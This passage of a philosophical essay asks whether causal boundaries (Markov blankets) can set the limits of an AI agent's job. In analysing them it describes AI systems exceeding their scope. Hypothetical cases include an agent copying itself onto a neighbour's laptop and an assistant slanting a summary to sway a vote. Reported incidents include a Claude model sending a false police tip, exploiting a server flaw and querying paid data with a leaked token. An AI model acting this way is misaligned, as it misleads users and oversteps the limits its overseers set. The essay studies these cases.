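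Nave and Raja intend this as an objection, but it also suggests ranking blankets by whether a system rebuilds them through its own activity. The skin would pass this test, while the stone on the shelf and the pair made of a burglar and a phone call would fail. The result would not depend on anyone's wishes. The test would still leave cells nested inside organs and organs inside people, so it could shorten the list of blankets without reducing it to one. It would also exclude the kitchen, which does not rebuild its own walls.

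### Does the mind stop at the skull?

In a long-running philosophical dispute about where the mind ends, people agree about the blankets but disagree about which one matters. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the body. In their best-known example, a man with failing memory writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories, so they count the notebook as part of his mind.

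Hohwy places the mind's boundary at the senses. In his account, the brain has a model of the world and has to infer everything beyond its Markov blanket. He defines internalism as the view that all perceiving and thinking happens within that blanket. Clark also uses Markov blankets, but describes the boundaries as "malleable (over time) and multiple (at a given time)".

Suppose one of the flatmates has a poor memory and keeps the landlord's phone number in a notebook. If we take her brain as the interior, her senses and muscles screen it off from the notebook. If we take her whole body and the notebook as the interior, a wider blanket screens both off from the rest of the flat. Both blankets can pass the test. Richard Menary and Alexander Gillett therefore conclude that a Pearl blanket is compatible with both Hohwy's view and Clark's, so it can't be used to choose between them. Facchin adds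 that if "internal" just means "inside the blanket", internalism is true by definition. If we drew the blanket around the notebook, the notebook would become internal, and the mind would still lie within its blanket.

Hohwy has proposed breaking the tie by choosing the system that minimises the most free energy. The steam governor is a weaker objection to this than to the earlier proposal, because a governor could minimise some free energy and still rank far below a brain. But researchers would have to agree on the variables before they could calculate how much free energy the flatmate minimises with and without her notebook.

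Other philosophers, such as Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein, hold that the mind's boundary can change with the activity, so the mind may include more of the world during some activities than others. Inês Hipólito and Thomas van Es reply that the processes that belong to an activity depend on what the researcher wants to explain. To explain how a baseball player catches a ball, a researcher might study the player, the ball and the field. To explain how he plays the game, the researcher has to add his teammates and the score. Explaining his weekly leisure routine would require a much larger system.

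Observation seems unlikely to settle the dispute about the notebook. If somebody changes a digit in it, Hohwy and Clark will both expect the flatmate to dial a wrong number. They can use the same causal graph with the same probabilities and disagree only about which parts of it to call "mind".

### Models, purposes and conventions

The argument at the start of this section is that boundaries are conventional because someone has to choose them. It conflates three different claims about boundaries.

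A boundary may be relative to a model without being a convention. Given a list of variables, a scale and a limit on leakage, whether a particular set of variables screens off the inside from the outside is a fact, and two people who had never communicated would calculate the same answer. Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger walking down a train moves slowly relative to the seats and fast relative to the track, and neither speed depends on an agreement between passengers.

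A boundary may instead be relative to a purpose, as with the baseball player. Victor Btesh and colleagues write that what falls inside a system is a modelling choice that depends on the modeller's goal. But their main example supports the view that it depends on whose point of view the model takes. An action that one agent experiences as its own is just an event in the world for another agent, and this would still be true if both agents had identical goals.

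Purposes can also give good reasons for a choice. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff defend realism by arguing that the choice of blanket isn't arbitrary, because scientists place it according to what they want to explain. A nurse who wants to prevent an infection should attend to the patient's skin, because the bedroom wall would be a much worse boundary for that purpose. Lewis's definition of a convention requires an alternative that everyone would be content to follow if the others did, and the nurse's choice has no such alternative.

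A convention in Lewis's sense also requires at least two parties with expectations about each other. A robot alone on an empty planet could choose a scale and a threshold without anyone expecting anything of it. Having to choose a boundary therefore doesn't by itself make the boundary conventional, so the fourth step of the argument is mistaken.

This only partly supports causal boundaries. Their ranking was supposed to be independent of what people wanted from the task, and a boundary that depends on a purpose fails that requirement even if it isn't a convention. The third step, that nothing in the system settles the choice, still needs an answer.

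### Thresholds and contour lines

Bruineberg and colleagues compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which they contrast with landscape features such as rivers. Kiefer and Hohwy reply that contour lines do represent something, since a walker who crosses several in a short distance can expect a steep climb. The comparison can be taken further than either side takes it. The lines at 90 and 100 metres each mark a real set of places, but neither is the edge of the hill. At a cliff, though, all the contours run so close together that it hardly matters which one we choose as the edge.

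Recent work increasingly treats causal boundaries in this graded way. Possati's 2025 measure of blanket strength gives a range of values, and it marks a boundary only once somebody picks a cut-off. Pearson's chemical spots have gradual boundaries. Among the widths he tried, lowering the limit on shared information from 0.15 bits to 0.1 doubles the width of the band required. Anyone marking the edge of such a spot would have to choose a limit, and the choice would make a large difference.

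The information shared between inside and outside may drop sharply at a wall or a membrane. Suppose four possible boundaries, each a little further out than the last, leave 0.30, 0.29, 0.02 and 0.01 bits of shared information. If we pick the innermost boundary that leaves no more than some threshold, every threshold from 0.02 to just under 0.29 bits picks the third. If the values instead fell gradually, from 0.30 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0 bits, thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 would pick three different boundaries. A robot could measure for itself how much the choice depends on the threshold by varying the threshold and seeing how far the boundary moves.

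A robot could treat the choice of scale in much the same way. If boundaries depend on scale, as in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, the skin and the walls of the flat can both be boundaries, each at its own scale. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* proposes picking the scale with the most effective information, which replaces a person's judgement with a rule. But the rule still involves a choice, because it gives full weight to states that the system almost never enters. More realistic weights could lead to a different scale. A boundary selected under many reasonable weightings would deserve more trust than one that depended on a particular weighting.

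Thresholds can become conventions. If laboratories all reported boundaries at 0.05 bits so that they could compare results, but would have been equally happy with 0.04, the threshold would meet Lewis's definition. But where the measured value changes sharply at the boundary, almost any other threshold would have given the same boundary.

### Can prediction do the ranking?

Ramstead suggests that scientists can rank proposed boundaries by model evidence, the probability a model assigned to the data before its settings were adjusted to fit them. Like the score Beck and Ramstead gave each run, it rewards accuracy and penalises needless complexity. A computer can calculate it, at least approximately, without human input.

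Prediction cannot decide between Hohwy and Clark in the notebook case, because they can share one model and label it differently. The data are then equally probable under both views. Prediction can rank blankets only when a blanket restricts what the model may do. Blankets do restrict the model in Beck and Ramstead's program, so a badly placed boundary produces worse predictions or a more complicated model.

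The ranking also depends on the measurements. Suppose that dividing the flat into rooms improves the robot's predictions by 0.1 bits for each thermometer and does nothing for the microphones. Dividing it into people improves them by 1 bit for each microphone and does nothing for the thermometers. If the gains simply add up, the winner depends on which sensors somebody installed:

| What the robot records | Gain from dividing by rooms | Gain from dividing by people |
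|---|---|---|
| 40 thermometers and 1 microphone | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 thermometers and 10 microphones | 0.5 bits | 10 bits |

Any observer could check the fact in each row, and the two facts don't conflict. But the score gives no reason to prefer one set of sensors to the other. We can't use model evidence to compare them either, because it only ranks models of the same data. Bruineberg and colleagues argue more generally that a scientist who has chosen the data has already chosen the level of analysis. For example, brain scans that record activity in small blocks of tissue can't reveal boundaries between single neurons.

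The programs' designers also rely partly on human judgement. Beck and Ramstead say that an ideal division would be compact and would also "largely agree with human intuition". Checking a new method against intuition is sensible, but when compactness and intuition disagree, as with the burnt stretch of fuse that some runs labelled as the object, people may be inclined to blame the program. In his commentary, Matteo Colombo raises a more basic doubt about whether active inference models have yet had enough predictive success to justify relying on them.

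Once the data and the scoring rule are chosen, prediction can therefore rank blankets without anyone's agreement, and some boundaries would probably do well under most choices of either. A person's skin matters for predicting temperature, sound, movement and chemistry, so a robot with almost any set of sensors would have reason to notice it. The edge of the kitchen depends more on what is being predicted, since it matters for heat and smells, less for sound, and hardly at all for who owns what.

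Even if one blanket clearly scored highest, it would only be the best boundary for prediction. Suppose a flatmate tells the robot not to disturb her while she sleeps. It might keep away from her skin, her bed or her whole room. If she sleeps soundly, any of these limits could suit them both, but they need to use the same one so that she knows where to leave the things she wants it to wash. Once they settle on the bed and each relies on that limit, it is a convention in Lewis's sense, even if her skin has the highest score.

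## From the edge of an agent to the limits of its job

Even if the robot could find everybody's boundary and nobody disputed it, the robot would know where the sleeping flatmate ends but not whether to wash the mugs, how many to wash, or what to wash them with. A Markov blanket marks where something ends. Getting from there to a scope, which concerns what an agent may do, takes a further argument, and Critch sketches one.

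### An agent with a goal and a scope

Consequentialism is the view that one should choose actions by their consequences. Alignment researchers worry about an AI that reasons this way without limit, because many goals would give it a reason to resist correction or escape its container. Critch proposes "scoped consequentialism" as a safer alternative. A scoped agent has a goal and a scope, and both its reasoning and its actions stay within the scope as it pursues the goal. Critch models this on ordinary employment, where a written scope of work mixes the results the worker should achieve with the features of the world the worker may consider and use.

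The scope may even limit what the worker should think about. Critch advises against folding the goal and the scope into a single score. One reason to agree is that a single score lets the agent leave the scope whenever doing so helps the goal enough. If the agent loses 5 points for leaving the scope but gains 8 from a shortcut outside it, it takes the shortcut for a net gain of 3. A separate scope would rule out the shortcut before the agent compared any scores.

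This definition doesn't mention boundaries. The hope is that, "to the extent that scopes are natural boundaries", a better account of natural boundaries could help researchers give AI systems scopes. Whether that condition holds depends on how a boundary would limit a job. The agent might have to keep its effects inside its own boundary, it might have to stay out of everyone else's, or it might be allowed to affect a person's life, but only through one channel.

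### Keeping effects inside the agent's own boundary

A rule that kept all of an agent's effects inside its boundary would have to close the active part of that boundary, so the robot couldn't lift a mug. Even an oracle couldn't do its job, because its answers affect whoever reads them.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, studied a softer limit, in which an AI pursues a goal but pays a penalty for changing the world:

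U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI meets its goal, R measures how far the world differs from one in which the AI was never turned on, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. If μ is large enough, the AI does nothing. Its designers could lower μ gradually until the AI starts to work, but there may be no setting at which it is both useful and safe, because even a tiny reduction might take it from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Sometimes any visible action would have large effects, because people would report it, discuss it and change their plans.

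A rule that an agent must keep its effects inside its boundary is also too lax, because the boundary can grow. Kirchhoff and his co-authors count a water boatman's air bubbles as part of its Markov blanket, and Clark counts a notebook as part of its owner's mind. Under this rule, a robot that counted the tools it relied on as parts of itself could do whatever it liked with a flatmate's vacuum cleaner.

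Copies could extend an agent's boundary much further. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical agents, bound to decide alike, each choose whether to cooperate. Critch argues that no Markov blanket makes one twin independent of the other, so each should model the other as part of the same organism for that decision. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* extends this to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of everything that runs the same reasoning. Such an agent considers all those parts of the world to be itself and draws its boundary around them. Critch proposes this for making decisions, not for granting permissions. But if scope followed the boundary, an agent could widen its scope by copying itself onto a neighbour's laptop. Fixing the boundary on the day the job starts would prevent that, but the robot still couldn't lift a mug, because the mug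 would be outside its boundary.

### Staying out of everybody else's

Suppose instead that the agent may do anything that doesn't cross someone else's boundary. The robot can now lift mugs to tidy the kitchen, but it can also stack them in a pyramid or stand in the hall. The rule permits all of these equally, because none of them crosses anyone's boundary. Some of its prohibitions may be worth having whatever the task, but they don't specify the task.

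In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the first post in his series, Critch suggests that boundaries matter in bargaining because they can fill a gap in game theory. Well-known models of bargaining need a "disagreement point", which is what each side ends up with if the talks fail. Boundaries could supply it, since people with a safe home can always go back there and mind their own business.

Suppose a client would pay up to £100 for a repair, and an electrician would do it for £40 or more. If both can safely walk away, neither has to accept a price outside that range. But the walls of their homes don't determine the price, which repair it is for, or whether they make a deal. Boundaries determine what each person has without an agreement, and the job is part of the agreement.

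The prohibitions also depend on which boundaries count, and whose. *«Boundaries», Part 1* defines a boundary as more than "an arbitrary constraint or social norm", but its examples range from cell membranes and skin to garden fences, firewalls and national borders. If only membranes and skin count, the robot is allowed to throw away the flatmate's sandwich. To protect the sandwich, the list has to include something like ownership, and fences often follow property lines. One commenter asked when an agent should disregard a spurious boundary, since people have drawn many boundaries arbitrarily or in the wrong place.

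### One channel into somebody's life

Critch uses an electrician to show how a job can open one boundary and create another. By default, the client's decisions are the boundary between the electrician and his home. She may not slip in and unplug his heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. When he asks for a repair, he opens that boundary, and the repair becomes a new one between her and the rest of his life. She may then affect his life only through repairs he has agreed to.

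This can be written as a screening-off condition. Let A be the electrician's actions, R the repairs and L the rest of the client's life:

I(A; L | R) = 0

Once we know the repairs, we can learn nothing more about the rest of the client's life from the electrician's actions. The client may sleep better because his bedroom is warm, but he would have slept just as well if somebody else had made the same repairs.

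Taken as a purely statistical test, the condition is too strict. A snowstorm might make the electrician late and also keep the client's mother from visiting. The electrician's lateness then carries information about the client's week, although she had no influence on it. A causal version avoids this:

P(L | do(A = a), do(R = r)) = P(L | do(R = r)) for every a and r

The "do" means somebody sets the variable instead of observing it. If the repairs stay the same, changing anything else the electrician does must not affect the client's life.

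The causal version covers only the electrician's influence on the client. If she reads a medical letter on the kitchen table and never acts on it, the client's life goes on as before, so a second condition is needed to limit what she may learn about him. Critch's definition of scope allows for such a condition because it includes what a worker may consider.

Real jobs meet such conditions only roughly. In one of Critch's examples, an electrician overhears her client talking to his mother on the phone about *Game of Thrones* and joins in with a joke. The joke affects his day in a way that has nothing to do with the repairs, but he has no reason to complain to her company. A limit on bits would not reliably permit the joke, since the number of bits doesn't measure harm.

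Limiting which effects the agent gains from may suit this case better. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. They train an agent so that it gets credit only for effects that reach its goal along causal paths that avoid the delicate part.

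In the simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10. A person is blocking the short way, but the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The modified agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, it does take the short way. An electrician with incentives like these could still make jokes, but she would gain nothing from using them to get a better review.

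This method removes the motive to influence the delicate part, but some influence may remain. Farquhar and colleagues also tested it on a simulated recommendation system rewarded for each click on an article. By design, the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to do harm, which seems hard to prove. Somebody also has to draw the causal graph and decide what is delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision".

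### The thermostat that sends e-mail

Critch then imagines that the electrician works out how to hack the client's broken thermostat so that it sends messages to his mother from his e-mail account. She directly affects only electrical equipment, and affects the mother only through it, but the client would still object. Critch explains that the messages don't contribute to the purpose of the work, which is to fix the thermostat. The client would object even to a message asking his mother to bring some wire cutters, because neither the thermostat nor the electrician should be sending mail from his account.

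Whether the screening-off condition catches the e-mail depends on what R includes. Suppose the electrician repairs the heating, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to add the e-mail program. She tosses another to decide whether to fit a bright display, which will keep the client awake, or a dim one. The table shows how many bits her choices still share with the client's life once we know R.

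| What R records | Bits left from the e-mail | Bits left from the display | What the condition forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the thermostat, including its software | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Whether the heating works | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Whether the heating works, and how bright the display is | 1 | 0 | The e-mail |

The last row gives the verdict most people would want, since a thermostat with a display has to have some brightness. But the wiring doesn't single out that row. Whoever wrote it already knew that choosing a display is part of replacing a thermostat and that writing to the client's mother isn't. The condition therefore restates the task domain rather than finding it. It is still useful for writing a limit down, because once people have specified R, an agent or an inspector can check for influence that bypasses it.

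A boundary around the e-mail account wouldn't set the limits of the electrician's job either. It could rule out the break-in in the example, since firewalls are on Critch's list of boundaries. But if the client had already allowed his thermostat to use the account, so that it could warn his landlord if the boiler failed, the electrician would only have to change an address in the settings. That change is part of her job if the client has asked her to send the warnings to his mother, who is at home all day, and outside her scope if he hasn't, even though the message takes the same path in both cases.

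The same problem arises for an AI agent with a single output. A coding agent that can affect the world only through changes to one program meets the condition strictly, and could still add a line that writes to every user's contacts. Armstrong and Levinstein accept a limit of this kind in their own version of the condition. They let an AI send one message, O, and compare two probability distributions over what happens in the world, W:

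P(W | X, O) and P(W | ¬X, O)

X means that the AI was turned on, and ¬X means that it wasn't and a random source happened to produce the same message. If the distributions match, the AI has had no influence except through the message, O. The message itself can still be very dangerous, and a hacked thermostat is one example.

Their next proposal comes closer to capturing purpose. They hold fixed a later announcement that the advice was good, rather than the message itself. For example, an AI might pick one of 1,000 stocks, and people make the announcement if that stock outperforms all the others. A random pick would succeed one time in 1,000. The world in which the AI's pick succeeds then has to resemble the world in which a random pick succeeds.

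For the thermostat, the announcement could be the client's statement that his heating works, and the comparison could be with repairs by other electricians. If half of those repairs leave a bright display and none includes an e-mail to a client's mother, the test allows the display and flags the e-mail, without anyone having to list the permitted features of a repair. But the test takes the normal practice of the trade as its standard, so it would also allow an electrician to leave scraps of cable behind the boiler if every electrician in town did so.

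An agent might instead learn the concept of a repair from examples. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this approach for the concept of low impact, which an AI would learn from cases in which a second AI is off. One concept that fits all those cases is "nothing happens if the second AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to separate such artificial concepts from natural ones. A system trained on human text would be unlikely to settle on "fix the heating, and on Fridays write to the client's mother", but the edge of the thermostat would not be the reason.

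### Purposes that nobody assigned

The thermostat shows that a channel needs a purpose. A defender of natural scopes can reply that some purposes exist without anyone assigning them. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even though nobody set that standard. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, explain such standards by how organisms maintain themselves. Pumping blood keeps the body alive, and the body maintains the heart, so the pumping helps explain why the heart still exists. On this account, a surgeon could learn from the body what counts as repairing its heart.

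Critch uses a similar idea to propose a lower and an upper limit on how much work an agent should do. For many tasks, he suggests, "enough" will usually mean enough to keep some living or life-supporting system working. A person needs enough food, a business needs enough money, and a highway needs enough repairs that it doesn't damage the cars and people on it. "Too much" will often mean violating the boundary of an existing system. His examples are encroaching on a person's autonomy, privacy or freedom, moving money from one company to another without permission, and destroying a beautiful park to make way for a road.

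Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, show how one might measure the lower limit. They want to know which information matters to a system itself, and object to theories that begin with a goal chosen by an outside scientist. They start from "viability", the degree to which a system continues to exist, which they usually measure by how little its physical state varies, though they allow other measures. To test whether information matters, they scramble the link between a system and its surroundings and see whether viability falls. For example, swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble within a year, but birds that have hidden food are more likely to die if moved to a random place, because their memories no longer lead them to the food.

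One could test a repair in a similar way, by how much it raises the client's chance of survival. Suppose the client is frail, and has a 99% chance of surviving the winter with heating but a 95% chance without it. The repair adds 4 percentage points, and the e-mail to his mother presumably adds none. This test separates the repair from the e-mail without relying on the client's request or the usual practice of the trade, which supports the idea of natural scopes.

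However, the answer depends on the timescale. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define their measures relative to a timescale, a division between system and environment, and a set of starting probabilities. For humans, they suggest a timescale between a tenth of a second and a hundred years. Over an hour, a broken thermostat makes almost no difference to the client's survival. Over twenty years, his mother's company might matter more than his heating, in which case an e-mail that got her to visit every Sunday would do more for his survival than the repair. Critch's upper limit would probably forbid the e-mail because it encroaches on the client's autonomy. But many other things, such as cooking him soup, would do the client good without violating any boundary, and they would still fall outside the job he hired an electrician to do.

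Kolchinsky and Wolpert also discuss choosing the timescale and the division that maximize the meaningful information. That rule might help a robot identify the client as an agent, but it wouldn't help the robot identify the job.

The thermostat's function is harder to ground than the heart's. Mossio and colleagues restrict their account to biological traits, though they think later work could extend it to artefacts. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects the usual view that an artefact's function depends on what its maker intended. Eaton instead proposes a historical account like the one that the philosopher Ruth Millikan and others have given for living things, in which a trait's function is what past instances of it did that explains why the trait still exists. Thermostats would then be for controlling temperature because that is why people have kept making them, whatever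 any one maker had in mind.

An agent could learn this without asking the client, and it would have grounds for treating the e-mail as outside a thermostat's function. But it would be learning from a history of people's choices, and what thermostats are generally for doesn't settle what this client wants from his. He might use it to keep a barrel of beer at 19 degrees, or want it on the wall as an antique with its wires cut.

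Survival is a good guide when a job is meant to keep somebody alive and the danger is plain, as with feeding a patient, restoring heat in winter or stopping a gas leak. Even then it sets only a minimum, since a client who has ordered new wiring for four rooms might survive with one working light. It is almost no help with proofreading a letter, sorting photographs or arranging mugs by colour. And some jobs are meant to stop a living system from working. A robot that cleans mould off the kitchen wall has done enough when the mould is dead, and an accountant who winds up a bankrupt company has to bring it to an end.

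Critch's own examples also rely on conventions. Moving money between two companies is "too much" only without the permission of the relevant stakeholders, and people decide who those are. People also have to decide whose survival counts. The electrician's visit involves at least two systems that need to survive, the client and the repair company. A thermostat that broke down again every winter would help keep the company in business, so somebody must already have decided that the repair is for the client.

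## Cases where causal boundaries and task domains disagree

In the hacked thermostat case, the wiring didn't determine the limits of the electrician's job. In other cases, judging an act by causal boundaries gives the opposite result from judging it by the task. The causal test is whether the act crosses a boundary, meaning that its influence enters or leaves something without using the proper channel. The task test is whether the act is within the agent's scope, as understood by the people who assigned the job. For example, a surgeon is allowed to cut a patient even though the cut crosses a boundary. Sending a false report through a public web form crosses no boundary, but it isn't allowed.

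### Cutting through the skin

A surgeon who removes a tumour has to cut through the patient's skin, which clearly crosses the patient's causal boundary. Outside influences are supposed to reach a person's interior through perception, and an anaesthetised patient perceives nothing. If the blade moved a centimetre to the left, the patient's interior would change while everything they saw and heard stayed the same. Yet the crossing is clearly part of the task, because a surgeon who had to stay outside the skin could not remove the tumour.

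An AI that treated skin as a boundary and protected it without exception would block surgery. The alignment researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) gives this example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a published exchange. He wants to use boundaries to write formal rules against harming people and overriding their autonomy. But a patient who consented to surgery could not stop an "overzealous boundary-protector" from blocking it unless the AI had some way to register that consent. The remedy he has in mind is "boundary protocols", an idea of Critch's, which would govern when a boundary may open. He thinks they would be strictly better than boundaries alone if they worked, but he wrote that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics and hoped that Critch could.

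Critch's paramecia suggest a starting point, because a crossing there is no violation if the creature's own decision rule is running and lets the other in. A patient under anaesthetic isn't deciding anything, so a protocol for surgery has to let a decision made on Monday govern a crossing on Tuesday. If D is the patient's decision and C is the operation, a minimal version might be

P(C | do(D = refuse)) = 0

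This means the operation would not happen if the patient refused. A well-run hospital meets this condition, unlike an attacker with a knife. But a surgeon who lies about the risks also meets it, because the patient could still have refused. The condition also does not cover a patient who arrives unconscious after a car crash, has made no decision, and needs an operation within the hour. Most people would allow the operation on the unconscious patient and forbid the one by the lying surgeon.

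Consent depends partly on convention. A hospital can't see what a patient wants, so it relies on a signature, a nod or the word "yes". These count as agreement because people expect each other to use and read them that way, and a shake of the head would work just as well if everybody used it to agree. The formula depends on such a practice too, because a machine has to classify certain movements of a mouth or a hand as "D = refuse". But whether a patient wants the operation is a fact about that patient, and no shared practice makes it true. The rule that surgeons should operate only on people who agree is not a convention in Lewis's sense either, since patients would not be equally happy with a rule that ignored their wishes.

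It is harder to say how far consent extends. Suppose the surgeon finds a second growth beside the first. The patient never thought about it, so she made no decision for the surgeon to follow. Whether the surgeon may remove it depends on the wording of the form, on what surgeons usually do and on the law. The same goes for who may decide for a child.

A commenter on davidad's exchange raises similar cases, asking whether euthanasia is always a violation if a bodily boundary rests on the continuation of life, and how much alcohol one person may serve another, given that even breathing out exposes other people to carbon dioxide. The commenter suspects that natural boundaries may be enough for rules about preserving life, but that the boundaries of property and communities depend on local law and custom and "vary wildly". The first claim seems optimistic because surgery often preserves life,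 yet the conditions under which a surgeon may cut through the skin, a natural boundary, are largely not set by nature.

### Changing a mind through the eyes and ears

Suppose one of the flatmates asks an AI assistant to summarise the arguments for and against a new tram line before a city vote on it. The assistant words its summary so that she turns against the tram. She reads all of it on a screen, so infiltration is zero, as it was when the robot lied about the sandwich. The assistant has crossed no boundary, but it has campaigned against the tram when she asked only for a summary.

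If she had asked for the strongest case against the tram, the same words on the same screen would have done the job well. The path of influence is the same in both cases, so studying it more closely can't show which one falls within the task.

Researchers who study persuasion by AI don't separate good influence from bad by the channel it comes through. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) follows psychology in defining influence as something that works through a person's reasoning rather than by physical force. By that definition, persuasion, deception and coercion all use the proper channel. A persuaded person comes to prefer the action, whereas a coerced person acts to avoid a bad consequence. Deception requires knowing what the other party can't check and keeping a false story consistent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately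 subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

These definitions are sensible but hard to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar distinction between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence, and treats it as difficult to draw. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks can't yet reliably tell helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation apart when an AI agent does the influencing. It also points out that parties who mean no harm, such as advertisers or platform operators, may exert this pressure through default settings and commercial incentives.

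A different causal test, which checks whether the message would have changed if the facts had, can catch some of this. Suppose the flatmate asks which of two electricity tariffs is cheaper, and each is equally likely to be. An honest assistant names the cheaper one, so its answer carries one bit of information about the price. An assistant that always recommends supplier B, because supplier B pays for it, gives an answer that carries no information about the price. But the test measures how closely a message depends on the facts, not whether anything bypassed a boundary. The summary of the tram debate could also pass it. The assistant might have included only true statements, and would have dropped any that turned out false, but could still have picked the ones that pushed her one way.

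Critch writes that letting someone else change your preferences is "a profound kind of vulnerability" and a kind of boundary opening. This sense of "boundary" is wider than the one infiltration measures, since a preference can change completely even if everything that enters comes through sight and hearing. He adds that the wider sense is hard to make precise because beliefs have rules for when they should change, such as Bayes' theorem, which gives how far evidence should shift a probability, but preferences have no comparable rules, apart from asking people which rules they would prefer.

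Sealing preferences off would not solve the problem, because people get along more easily when they come to share preferences, which Critch regards as a useful feature of human cooperation. He hopes to learn from embryos, whose cells open and close channels to their neighbours as they build a body. If that work produced good rules for changing preferences, an AI could follow them, and judgements based on causal boundaries might come closer to what people want. The rules still would not settle the tram case, because the flatmate could have changed her mind by a proper process, after weighing good evidence, and the assistant would still have done a job she hadn't given it.

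### A form that anyone may fill in

The third case is a real one. In July 2026 a Claude model working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic flaw in software, working around a restriction to reach data, and using link shorteners to get around limits in a tool.

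The police built the form so that strangers could send them information. If a police department has a boundary in Critch's more abstract sense, the form belongs to its perceptions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the department found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems, and that it said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached the centre that would have vetted it. The tip therefore entered by the proper channel and was soon stopped by the department's own filter, so in causal terms nothing crossed the boundary.

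The act was still outside the task, because trying out a web page does not include telling the police about a murder. The written instructions only partly explain why. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A false tip is arguably destructive, but to see that, the model would have needed to consider what a tip line is for and that a message sent there counts as a claim to know something. The same words would have been harmless on a practice copy of the form. Anthropic judged from the transcript that the model seemed to be making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

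So the causal boundary and the written rules both left the same gap, and a practice that everyone involved took for granted filled it. The failure of the written rules gives some support to people who doubt that conventions can reliably limit an agent, but it doesn't support replacing conventions with causal boundaries, which would have failed too.

In another incident in Anthropic's account, Claude crossed both the causal boundary and the limits of its task when it used a software flaw to run commands on a server. The commands bypassed the inputs that the server was meant to accept, and nobody had asked for them. The account also includes a mixed case, involving data behind a fee. Search Engine Journal describes a public dashboard that gave every visitor an access token, which a model then used to query the underlying database without paying. The software accepted anyone with a token and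 did not enforce the fee, so an agent that looked only for barriers would have found none.

Anthropic called the real-world impact of these incidents minimal and notified the government agencies involved. It also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. The suspension is a causal boundary imposed as a precaution. It should work well against false tips, but it also blocks every legitimate use of a live website, so it does not describe what the models were supposed to be doing.

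Developers judge whether an agent has gone too far by what people intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked a model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that the connection permitted but that Anthropic calls "unsanctioned", meaning beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly includes tests of whether agents exceed their permissions and whether they attack infrastructure outside their authorised task. An evaluator can't run either test without knowing what somebody authorised.

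### Money in two accounts

Critch thinks that approximate directed Markov blankets can describe the boundaries between two companies' accounts. This seems right. Let X be a firm's balance today and X′ its balance tomorrow. Then

X′ = X + payments in − payments out

where the payments are those that the bank has accepted. Once we know today's balance and the accepted payments, nothing else in the world tells us more about tomorrow's balance. A fire in the warehouse, a rival's bankruptcy and a thief's plans can all affect the balance, but only by way of a payment that the bank accepts. The boundary passes the test for interventions as well, because changing any of those things while holding the accepted payments fixed would leave the balance where it was. Somebody who had never heard of banking could discover this by studying the figures.

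The boundary between two firms' bank balances comes from enforced rules and very little from physics. The balances may be two rows in one database on the same disk, and a single command could alter both. They stay separate because the bank's software and staff refuse orders that lack the right password or signature, and because courts and regulators punish banks that get this wrong. If everyone stopped enforcing those rules, the blanket would disappear even though the disk would be unchanged. Money itself works only because people who accept it expect others to accept it from them.

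A convention can therefore produce a real causal boundary. Smith and Varzi give the more visible example of national borders, which gain posts and barbed wire after somebody draws them on a map. This weakens the contrast between boundaries that people agree on and boundaries that an agent could find for itself. An agent could meet the first requirement by finding the edge of a bank account without asking anyone, but that edge would still be the result of an agreement. The agent would also need to keep checking, because a change in banking law could move the boundary overnight.

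The agent would learn the convention only as far as the bank enforces it. Suppose a firm gives a bookkeeping agent a login to pay suppliers, and the agent sends £5,000 to a company the firm has never dealt with. The password is correct, so the bank accepts the order and the money leaves through the usual payment channel. The agent has crossed no causal boundary, but the owner would say it had stolen from the firm, or had at least made a bad mistake. The bank checks who is giving the order, but the limit of the task also depends on what the payment is for.

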